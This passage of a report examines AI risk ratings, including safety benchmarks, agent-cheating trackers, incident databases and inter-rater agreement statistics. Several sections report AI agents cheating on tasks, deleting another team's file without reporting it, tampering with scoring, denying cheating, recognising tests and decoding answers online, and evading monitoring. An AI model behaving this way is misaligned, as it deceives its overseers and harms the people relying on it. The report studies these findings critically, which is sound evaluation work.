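| Risk | Tests that count | Weight of each test in the overall score |
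|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1 | 25% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 2 | 12.5% |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 8.3% |
| Harmful manipulation | 11 | 2.3% |

With these weights, xAI scores 59.6 and the Chinese company Z.ai scores 59.3. If every test counted equally, Z.ai would lead by 53.1 to 50.6. Neither weighting is obviously right, but users of the dashboard can't change the weights, though they can choose between average and worst case.

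The only loss-of-control test is a multiple-choice questionnaire. It asks the model, for example, if it would like to gain power or avoid being shut down, and if it would join other AI systems in acting against humans. A model can learn to pick the modest answer and still ignore its user's limits when it has a task to finish, so a quarter of the grade rests on rather thin evidence. Some of the manipulation tests are also only loosely related to the risk they are meant to measure. One attributes a famous quotation to the wrong person and checks whether the model corrects the mistake. Emmerson and colleagues accept that reasonable experts may disagree about which benchmarks belong under which risk.

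The dashboard also shows three tests that don't affect the grade. One measures how often models answer legitimate questions about computer security. Anthropic's models score 54.6, and models from Mistral, which has the lowest overall grade, score 98.8. The team left this test out of the grade because it doesn't measure the risk of a cyberattack. It still helps readers interpret the grade, since a model that refused every request would look perfectly safe.

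### Adding capability to the score

A model that agrees to help with a cyberattack does more damage if it is good at hacking. The dashboard therefore has a slider that mixes a model's safety score *s* with its capability *c*, which comes from a general index of model ability by the company Artificial Analysis:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The user sets the weight *w* between 0 and 1. At 0 the score equals the safety score, and at 1 it depends only on how weak the model is. In an invented example, model A has a safety score of 75 and a capability score of 60, and model B has scores of 60 and 30.

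| Weight on capability (w) | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 | 60.0 | A |
| 0.25 | 64.1 | 62.4 | A |
| 0.5 | 54.8 | 64.8 | B |
| 1 | 40.0 | 70.0 | B |

At a weight of 0.5, for example, A's score is the square root of 75 × 40, or 54.8, and B's is the square root of 60 × 70, or 64.8. B scores higher than A when the weight is above about 0.29. Test results can't show whether 0.25 or 0.5 is the right weight.

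The formula also penalises capability in a model that never fails. At a weight of 0.5, a model with a perfect safety score of 100 and a capability of 60 gets 63. A weak model with a safety score of 50 and a capability of 10 looks safer, with 67. Multiplying each model's shortfall in safety by its capability would avoid this, since a model with no failures would have no measured risk. A would still look riskier than B (25 × 60 = 1,500, against 40 × 30 = 1,200). A general ability index is also only a rough guide to dangerous abilities, since a model may write excellent legal summaries and be mediocre at hacking.

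### AILuminate's relative grades

A B+ on the Systemic Risk Index corresponds to a fixed range of scores, regardless of how other models perform. MLCommons, an industry consortium, instead compares each system with a reference system in its AILuminate safety benchmark. The current version, 1.0, has more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. A set of fine-tuned language models checks each reply against a written standard and counts the violations.

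To build the reference, MLCommons takes the two safest systems it can find among open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and combines their results. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download, and 15 billion parameters is small by current standards. Suppose this reference gave violating replies to 2% of prompts. The grades would then work out as follows:

| Grade | Rule | Violating replies, if the reference has 2% |
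|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Over 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | Over 3%, up to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference | Under 1% |
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% violating replies | Under 0.1% |

"Good" therefore means competitive with the best small open models, which is a lower standard than a parent might assume. A system's grade can also change when the system doesn't. If MLCommons chose a new reference with 1% violations, a chatbot with 0.9% would drop from "Very Good" to "Good". Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, which is 0.1%. "Very Good" requires less than half the reference's rate, so once the reference falls below 0.2%, every system that meets that requirement will be rated "Excellent" and none will be rated "Very Good".

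One practical advantage of a relative scale is that nobody has to decide how many dangerous replies are acceptable. It suits a company choosing among available chatbots better than a school deciding whether to use one at all. MLCommons requires anyone who quotes a grade to give the language, benchmark name, version, system tested and date of retrieval, so readers can at least look up what the grade meant at the time.

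*AILuminate*, the paper that introduced version 1.0, lists twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, privacy, defamation, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law. Systems get a grade for each hazard and an overall grade. The separate grades matter because the overall grade depends on the percentage of replies that are violations, and a defamatory answer counts the same as one that helps build a weapon.

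Each test is one prompt and one reply. MLCommons leaves out hazards that need a longer context, and AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported MLCommons' warning that version 1.0 may miss what happens in longer, more complex interactions. The homework chatbot could get "Very Good" for self-harm by recognising single messages about it, and still fail a pupil who takes twenty messages to mention it. A draft companion benchmark, Jailbreak 0.5, measures how much a system's safety declines when users try to trick it into breaking its rules, but MLCommons has so far published those results without naming the models.

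### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

Private prompts are one defence against companies that train their models to pass a test. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* introduces BenchRisk, a scheme that gives benchmarks points for defences like this. The researchers reviewed 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, and 196 measures that would help. They grouped the failures under five headings: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity.

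Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1, as if it were certain to happen. Every measure a benchmark adopts cuts the severity or the likelihood by a set proportion, so two measures that each halve the likelihood reduce it from 1 to 0.25. The benchmark earns points equal to the reduction in severity × likelihood.

One of the failures is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like and adjust a model until it passes. The researchers set the severity of this failure at 0.8. AILuminate limits how often developers can run the official test, which cuts the likelihood by 70%. This lowers the risk from 0.80 to 0.24, and AILuminate gets the difference of 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, has no such limit and gets no points. It does better on another failure, in which a developer builds the benchmark's scoring system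 into the product. WinoGrande gets 0.8 points here because it checks answers against a fixed list, so developers have no legitimate reason to do that. AILuminate gets 0.7 for keeping its scoring system secret.

All 26 benchmarks had significant weaknesses under at least one heading. BenchRisk is more useful for finding those weaknesses than for ranking benchmarks, because the severities and reductions are expert estimates. Its additive scoring also lets several small precautions offset one fatal gap. Scorers can disagree even on the yes-or-no question of whether a benchmark has adopted a measure. When five of the researchers separately scored BBQ, the bias test described earlier, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures.

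A secret test stays useful for longer, but outsiders can't examine its questions. The Systemic Risk Index publishes its code and data so that anyone can rerun or challenge it, but future models may then train on its rewritten items too. MLCommons publishes half its prompts and keeps the other half private, which seems a sensible compromise because outsiders can see what kind of questions the test contains but developers can't memorise the official version.

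### Counting how often agents cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, keeps its test items private. Its public tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks. One measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which gives more direct evidence about control than a questionnaire does. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Tampering with the scoring program also counts as cheating.

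The benchmark puts 20 models through 25 scenarios, with repeated runs. These are some of the results:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
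| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Faisal describes GPT-6.2 Astra as cheating in 0.8% of scenarios, which can't be right, because one scenario is 4% of the total. The average also doesn't show how a model's cheating is spread across scenarios. A rate of 4% could mean that it cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others, or once in every 25 runs of each. A company could avoid the first pattern of cheating by keeping the agent away from one kind of task, but that wouldn't work for the second. Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, so readers can look into how the cheating is spread.

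The uncertainty is large for the better models. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact ranking near the top means little, but the whole range is far from the rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models, for example, were among the strongest against instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

Gray Swan's figures for chemical and biological misuse show why a likelihood should be stated for a given amount of use. Each figure is the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, which for chemical weapons is 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but people who want such help are unlikely to stop after one refusal.

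### How testers detect cheating, and how models detect tests

A cheating rate also depends on what the testers notice. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in the institute's cyber tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Testers therefore cannot rely on asking the agent instead of reading the record.

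*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in coding tasks so that a program, rather than a human or LLM judge, can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count of cheating more reliable, but it leaves out any other ways to cheat that an agent may find.

Agents with internet access can also contaminate a test while they are taking it. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that the testers didn't mean to make available. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Anthropic found in March that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online. Rewording the questions might not have prevented this.

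A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, which would make any of these ratings too favourable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the limits of testing only the final version of a model shortly before release. By then, the company's staff may have used the model for months, and the danger can depend on how well the company monitors it. Apollo, which tests models for AI companies, wants outside evaluators to work inside those companies with the same access as employees. This would help them assess early versions and internal use, but a model could still recognise an embedded evaluator's test.

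Records of real use provide a partial check on test results. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% (the two groups may overlap). These rates aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's, because agents in test scenarios have an incentive to misbehave that is absent from many ordinary sessions.

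Not every failure causes harm. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model classified 41% of them as causing no real damage and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people probably post about dramatic cases more often, so the true share of severe cases may be lower. A 4% cheating rate in a test is still a reason for caution, but it doesn't measure the chance of damage.

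### People testing finished products

Common Sense Media's researchers first ask the company for information, and proceed whether or not it replies. They list every feature that needs testing and write a test plan specific to the product, drawing on expert advice, existing benchmarks and real conversations between children.

The testers then play curious, vulnerable or provocative teenagers in both single exchanges and longer conversations. They often repeat prompts, which makes occasional failures easier to catch. If a chatbot mishandles a certain message 5% of the time, twenty runs have a 64% chance of revealing the problem.

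The researchers give the product a risk level on each of Common Sense Media's eight principles: AI should keep young people safe, be effective, prioritise fairness, put people first, support human connection, be trustworthy, use data responsibly, and be transparent and accountable. These cover much that automated safety tests leave out. For example, a chatbot can refuse every dangerous request and still do badly on human connection if it encourages a lonely teenager to prefer it to friends.

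In this assessment, the researchers give special attention to "Red Lines", harms so severe that one failure could be irreversible. The current list covers suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation of minors, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and reinforcing beliefs detached from reality. The researchers choose which to test based on the product's purpose and features.

Each test plan sets its own minimum scores, such as the current 95% for recognising clear disclosures of a crisis. A chatbot that recognises 95 out of 100 test messages has met that minimum, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Using more test messages would narrow that range.

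For every harm they document, the researchers look up its consequence and likelihood in the risk matrix that the homework example borrowed. Its five likelihood levels produce only three different sets of results:

| Likelihood | Negligible harm | Limited harm | Considerable harm | Significant harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Minimal | Minimal | Low | Moderate | High |
| Infrequent or occasional | Minimal | Low | Moderate | High | Unacceptable |
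| Probable or expected | Low | Moderate | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The table has the usual faults of a risk matrix, but the researchers let any severe harm that happens with "meaningful frequency" determine the overall rating, even if the other results are good.

The researchers also consider the number of users and whether a family can switch a feature off, which the table leaves out. If 4% of crisis messages go unrecognised, a small app that receives 100 of them misses 4, and a popular one that receives 10,000 misses 400. Common Sense Media would take the second case more seriously. Its researchers and advisers decide how much more, which is one reason it doesn't present its ratings as the output of a formula.

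### The method applied to mental health apps

In August 2026, Common Sense Media's latest assessment covered AI mental health apps. The organisation's *AI products need a key benchmark* summarises the finding that the market is unregulated, unstable and "in some cases actively harmful to teens". A reader can check the first two claims, which are about law and business, without testing any app, but the third depends on how the apps behave.

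For an app like this, the method requires testers to play distressed teenagers over long conversations, and the Red Lines on self-harm, disordered eating and false beliefs are relevant. In an invented example, one app encourages a delusion in 3 of 60 such conversations and does well at everything else. If the researchers count 5% as "infrequent", the table gives "Unacceptable" when they judge the consequence severe and "High" when they judge it significant.

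Averaging the ratings would hide the problem. If the five risk levels are numbered 1 to 5, seven principles rated "Minimal" and one rated "Unacceptable" average 1.5, halfway between "Minimal" and "Low". A parent who saw that result would have no reason to suspect that the app sometimes reinforces delusions.

The published sentence describes a whole market, so a parent can't use it to find out which apps are harmful. "In some cases" could mean two apps or twenty. A parent deciding about a particular app needs to see that app's rating and the failures it was based on.

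Common Sense Media compares its work to independent crash tests for cars. Both test the finished product instead of relying on the maker's assurances. But crash testers put comparable cars through the same test, while Common Sense Media writes a new test plan for each product. A custom plan is better at finding an unusual app's weaknesses, but it makes ratings harder to compare across products. The organisation is turning some of its methods into automated tests that run alongside its human testers, with help from the technical groups Transluce and Humane Intelligence. Running a common set of those tests on every product would make comparisons easier.

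Some of the Institute's funding comes from companies whose products it rates. Common Sense Media discloses this and says it has full editorial independence. Companies see the findings before publication and can point out factual errors, but they can't approve or edit the report. Gray Swan has a similar conflict because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for its public tests itself. Such funding doesn't show that a rating is biased, but it makes the choice between "significant" and "severe" more sensitive, because that choice can move a funder's product from "Unacceptable" to "High". Readers can judge the choice only if they can see the conversations behind it.

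## Ratings built on recorded incidents

Incident records describe harm that people noticed in ordinary use, so they can reveal problems that testers didn't think to look for. To turn these records into a rating, someone has to collect reports, decide which ones count as AI incidents, code how severe each was and attribute a cause. If usage figures exist, the rater can then divide the number of incidents by the amount of use.

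### From a news story to a severity score

The AI Incident Database, probably the best-known public collection, holds more than 1,200 incidents. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news stories, and editors group reports about the same event. The database includes near misses and alleged harms. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically and separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could have caused harm. The AI Vulnerability Database records weaknesses in AI systems, whether or not they have hurt anyone. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts harms by severity.

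A collection built from news stories contains only the incidents that journalists heard about and thought worth printing. If a homework chatbot gives one pupil a dangerous chemistry answer, several newspapers may cover it, but none will report that a thousand pupils learned a little less by using it. Someone who is refused a loan may never find out that an AI model was involved. A rise in reports can therefore mean more harm, more use or more press interest.

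One recorded incident began in 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly said that passengers could claim the bereavement discount after booking, and the airline later refused to pay it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, published a severity scale that a rater could apply to this case:

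| Impact score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 5 | Leaked personal information, physical harm, regulatory breach |
| 4 | Security compromise, reputational damage, systemic misinformation |
| 3 | Hallucinations, excessive trust caused by the interface, declining quality |
| 1–2 | Problems confined to prototypes, internal systems or research |

The chatbot invented a policy, so the incident scores 3. A rater who counted the airline's bad publicity as reputational damage could give it a 4. The levels depend more on the kind of failure than on the amount of harm, so a leaked email address and a death can both score 5. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, any loss under $10,000 is "negligible", so Moffatt's case would be at the lowest level.

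The cause is also debatable. The chatbot gave the wrong answer, but the airline put the chatbot on its website and then refused to honour what it had told a customer. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this argument. A database editor who blames only the underlying model would omit the airline's part.

Even perfectly coded incident records give only a count of incidents. Suppose chatbot A has 12 recorded incidents in 100 million conversations, and chatbot B has 3 in 5 million. A has four times as many incidents, but B's rate is five times as high (0.6 per million conversations, against 0.12). AI companies rarely publish the usage figures needed to calculate these rates.

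Driverless cars are an exception, because their operators log the miles driven, and in 2021 the US road-safety regulator began requiring companies to report crashes. Researchers can therefore calculate crashes per million miles and compare that rate with human drivers' on similar roads.

### CORTEX

Muhammad and colleagues use incident counts as one part of a larger score. They sort incidents into 29 kinds of failure, such as hallucination and leaks of personal information, and score each kind in five layers.

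| Layer | What it contains | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Likelihood and impact, combined by a curve (U) | 35% |
| 2 | Sensitivity of the setting (C) and level of regulation or oversight (G) | 15% each |
| 3 | Technical exposure (T) | 10% |
| 4 | Public reach (E) and the risk left after safeguards (R) | 10% and 15% |
| 5 | A simulation that varies the inputs | None |

Likelihood (L) depends on how many incidents of that kind the AI Incident Database contains compared with other kinds. Impact (I) comes from the severity scale. With both divided by 5 so that they run from 0 to 1, the published scores follow these equations:

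U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I)

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

For hallucinations in a general-purpose chatbot, likelihood is 4 and impact is 3, so U is 0.763 and contributes 0.267 to the score. The other five terms contribute 0.438. The total is 0.705, just over the 0.70 needed for "High".

Those five terms are the same for every kind of failure in the same chatbot, so all its failures score between 0.438 and 0.770, whatever the incident record contains. None can be rated "Minimal" (below 0.30) or "Critical" (0.85 or more). With the paper's default values for an automated essay grader, a failure with a likelihood of zero scores 0.50, which is "Moderate".

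The curve flattens the scores for the worst combinations of likelihood and impact, although Muhammad and colleagues write that it makes them "escalate disproportionately". Raising the product of the original scores from 0 to 5 adds 0.16 to the final score, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds 0.01. Oversight also affects the score oddly, because a company whose AI management system passes outside audits gets a higher value for G and so a higher risk score.

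The ratings are also only loosely tied to the incident record. The paper describes sorting more than 1,200 incidents, but its counts for the 29 groups add up to 624. Model copying and misaligned reinforcement learning have 12 incidents each, yet one has a likelihood rating of 2 and the other a 1.

The only validation is the simulation in the fifth layer, which varies the inputs slightly and recalculates the score. For discriminatory outcomes, the highest-scoring failure, the median was 0.769 and nine in ten results were at or below 0.783. This shows that small changes to the inputs make small changes to the score, which the formula already guarantees, but not that failures with higher scores do more harm. Some of the reported results also conflict with the formula. Muhammad and colleagues write that lowering R from 0.60 to 0.55 raised some scores by 0.02 to 0.03, but the formula gives a fall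 of 0.0075.

They acknowledge that incident databases suffer from underreporting and that their impact scores still rely heavily on expert judgement.

### OWASP's vote and incident record

OWASP gives expert judgement an explicit weight in its list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' opinions. For the August 2026 edition, OWASP also tested those opinions against what founder Steve Wilson called "thousands of real-world incidents".

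According to ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed Wilson, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then used automated classifiers to sort the 6,639 with enough detail. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because project leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

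Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists the changes:

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (input that changes a model's behaviour) | 1 | 1 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (too many permissions or too much autonomy) | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources) | 10 | 6 |
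| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Exposure of hidden context, such as a system's instructions | 7 | 8 |
| Weaknesses in stored search data | 8 | 9 |
| Improper handling of outputs | 5 | 10 |

Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because security teams fight prompt injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but one could say the same of any risk that experts fear and the record doesn't show. Counts of blocked attacks would help test OWASP's explanation.

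Misinformation had the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. It rose only two places, which Invicti calls "probably still conservative". The best reason to collect incident data is to catch what voters overlooked, and a quarter of the weight may be too little for that.

OWASP presumably applied the weights to underlying scores, because applying them to simple ranks would have produced a different order. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incident record, so its weighted average rank would have been at least 3.5, behind disclosure of sensitive information, where the two sources agreed. If OWASP did weight scores, the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote also mattered.

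Many of the 7,714 records come from vulnerability databases, which list weaknesses that someone has found but that may never have harmed anyone.

### Severity scores and actual attacks

Software security is a good place to check whether severity scores predict events, because researchers keep separate records of flaws and of the attacks that use them. Heaton (2026), in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, compared 400,837 public flaws with a list of those that attackers are known to have exploited. Of the 54,012 flaws with a CVSS score of 9.0 or higher, 626 (1.2%) were on that list.

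That is nearly three times the rate for the whole collection, so the score carries some information. But 188 of the 1,733 exploited flaws scored below 7.0, so an organisation that fixed only flaws scoring 7.0 or higher would have left about one in nine exploited flaws open. Heaton used current scores, which tend to rise after publication, so the scores available when a flaw first became public may have been less useful.

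CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely an attack is, so these results are mainly a reason not to use it as a complete risk rating. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends that security teams also consider evidence of exploitation, how exposed the affected system is and how an attack would affect the business.

The number of recorded flaws has since grown sharply. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI tools that search for flaws, and says the share that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%.

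VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the flaws published, down from 1.9% in the first half of 2025. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, or 1.3%. The Next Web reports that the number of exploited flaws grew by 10% over the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%.

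The 495 can include flaws published years earlier, so the 1.4% isn't the chance that a new flaw will be exploited. The 1% that CyberScoop reported for 2025 covered only flaws published that year, so the two percentages don't show a rise. The number of published flaws also depends on who may register one. More organisations can now issue ID numbers for flaws, which increases the count of recorded flaws but not of exploited ones. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, displays the two counts separately for this reason.

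Lists of exploited flaws have gaps too. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy servers that VulnCheck set up with a popular medical records system. Over 23 days, the servers recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws. None of the eight was on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, so a researcher who relied on that list would have counted them all as unused.

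Timing also limits severity scores. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found that 23% of the exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 showed evidence of attack on or before the day of publication. Even a perfect score would have come too late to prevent the first attack on those flaws.

### Recording every output

Incident databases start with failures, so they lack a record of the times when nothing went wrong. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *AI Epidemiology*, proposes recording every recommendation that an AI system makes to a professional, such as a doctor or loan officer. Software would fill in eight fields in the background:

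| What the software records | Fields |
|---|---|
| The exchange | The question, the AI system's answer and its reasoning |
| An assessment, each graded high, medium or low | Risk level of the case, fit with guidelines, accuracy |
| The expert's response | Whether the expert overrode the answer, and what they did instead |

A hospital could then calculate the share of a certain kind of advice that its doctors reject. But a rejection isn't a harm, and doctors can be wrong, so Tempest-Walters would also track what happens to patients.

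The proposal hides the grades from experts so that the grades don't influence their decisions. But once the software has learned which answers tend to fail, it shows a warning beside similar ones. A doctor who then overrides an answer may be reacting to the warning, so later overrides are weaker evidence that the warning was right.

In a first clinical test in October 2025, GPT-5 gave advice on three eye cases, and a second AI tool filled in the fields using professional clinical guidelines. A consultant ophthalmologist accepted all nine summaries of the exchanges and eight of the nine grades. Tempest-Walters reports an "intraclass correlation", a measure of agreement between raters, of 0.89 for the grades, but that figure is just the share of grades accepted, eight divided by nine.

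The tool graded all three answers "high" for both accuracy and fit with guidelines, so the test couldn't show whether it recognises a bad answer. The ophthalmologist overrode one answer, which recommended laser treatment for a patient at risk of glaucoma, because local practice called for further assessment first. The proposal sets an answer's initial reliability at the lower of its two grades, so the only answer the doctor rejected would have started with the top reliability rating. Tempest-Walters plans a larger study of at least 500 cases that tracks outcomes.

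### How much a clean record proves

Even complete records are little help in estimating the risk of rare harms, just as ten years without an epidemic are little help in estimating the yearly risk of one. If a new version of the homework chatbot receives 1,000 messages about self-harm and nobody finds a miss, the true miss rate could still be one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. For catastrophes that have never happened, raters must rely on expert estimates and risk models.

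More months of use would help, but the maker may replace the model before then. Pooling the records of several versions works only if the versions behave alike. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, so a rating based on the older model's incidents could make the newer one look much worse than it is. An update can also introduce a failure that the older records don't contain.

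## Whether different raters reach the same rating

One specialist rated the homework chatbot "moderate" and the other rated it "high". From two ratings of one chatbot, the district can't tell whether a gap like that is typical. To find out, researchers give several raters the same material and rubric, have them work separately, and compare many scores. How well the raters appear to agree depends on what they had to judge and, to a large degree, on which statistic the researchers chose.

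### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same score. It can be misleading because raters sometimes agree by luck. If two people each call nine chatbots in ten "low risk" without looking at any of them, they will agree on about 82% (0.9² + 0.1²).

Cohen's kappa, which appeared earlier as a check on LLM judges, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

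*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) presents a framework for judging how secure an AI project is from the files in its public code repository. An assessor scores each security control, such as scanning the code for vulnerabilities, from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). A second assessor independently rescored 15 controls in each of two projects, using only a fixed list of files. The two assessors gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases, or 60%.

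Chance agreement depends on how often each assessor used each score:

| Score | First assessor | Second assessor | Chance that both give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 0.173 |
| 1 | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 9 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0.002 |

The last column adds up to 0.32, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32), or 0.41.

This version of kappa treats a 0 against a 1 as the same size of disagreement as a 0 against a 3. Weighted versions give partial credit for near misses. Kappa rises to 0.58 if the penalty grows in proportion to the gap, and to 0.73 if it grows with the square of the gap. The assessors were within one level of each other in 29 of the 30 cases (96.7%). That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since chance alone would put 68% of pairs that close, given the frequencies in the table.

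The disputes arose mostly where a project's documentation described a practice but the repository had no file that proved it. The only two-level gap was over vulnerability scanning in the KServe project, where one assessor gave a 0 and the other gave a 2. In seven of the twelve disputes, one assessor gave a 0 and the other gave a higher score. Some of these gaps could change the final result, because a 0 on a core safeguard is enough for the framework to give an attack its highest feasibility level.

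The framework always produces the same result from the same scores, but different assessors may enter different scores. Huang and colleagues ran 302 formal checks on the calculation and found no errors, but the calculation can't correct for those differences. When the assessors still found the evidence ambiguous after a second look, they kept the lower score. This cautious rule produces a single answer without establishing which assessor was right.

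### Two coefficients for the same ratings

Correcting for chance can also mislead, especially when nearly everything belongs in one category. Aviv and colleagues' catalogue of threats to Google's payment protocol included 16 that an automated tool had missed. Two annotators judged whether each was a valid threat that the rest of the catalogue didn't already cover. One said yes to 15 and the other to all 16. They agreed on 94% of the threats, but the agreement expected by chance is also 94%, so kappa is exactly 0, the same value expected from two people guessing.

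The same problem affects their larger study, which tested whether people reach the same result with AIVSS, OWASP's score for flaws in AI agents. Eight raters, four from universities and four from industry, worked separately on 25 threats. All eight rated five threats, and four rated each of the other 20, for a total of 120 ratings. For each threat, a rater answered 11 CVSS questions and scored ten features of the agent. The researchers then calculated the score and severity band.

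| Statistic | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement between pairs of raters | 92.3% | 84.6–98.0% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.802 | 0.520–0.978 |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.984 | 0.963–1.000 |

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. It works with any number of raters and allows for missing ratings, which was necessary in this study because nobody rated all 25 threats. Gwet's AC2 estimates chance agreement differently. It assumes that raters guess only some of the time, that a guess could land in any band, and that ratings concentrated in a few bands indicate less guessing.

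Both coefficients used squared penalties, so with four bands, two ratings one band apart count as one-ninth of a full disagreement.

An invented example shows how much the coefficients can differ. Suppose that in 100 pairs of ratings, 92 pairs match and 8 have one Medium and one High. Three-quarters of all the ratings are Medium and the rest are High. Each coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

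| Coefficient | Observed disagreement | Expected by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.9% | 4.2% | 0.79 |
| AC2 | 0.9% | 64% | 0.99 |

Alpha estimates chance agreement by shuffling the ratings people gave. These are all Medium or High, so even a random pair is at most one band apart. AC2's estimate also allows for random Low and Critical ratings, which nobody gave, so the raters' agreement looks excellent by comparison.

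Alpha is probably more useful than AC2 to a security team, which needs to know whether raters can tell a High threat from a Medium one. Alpha's interval is wide partly because the study had only 25 threats to resample. Aviv and colleagues had set 0.61 as the minimum for the lower end of AC2's interval, and the result met it. They took that threshold from a guide to interpreting kappa, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated it for this form of AC2. Alpha's interval extends below 0.61. The study is good evidence that the bands are fairly reproducible, but 0.984 overstates how reproducible they are.

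The 92.3% agreement was also on the band, not on the 21 answers behind it. The study used AIVSS's older averaging rule, under which a half-point change in one feature moves the score by at most 0.25. Medium runs from 4.0 to 6.9, so two raters could differ by half a point on all ten features and still both rate a threat Medium. The questionnaire also described each threat and fixed the type of deployment. Raters who had to find the threats themselves might well have agreed less.

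### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

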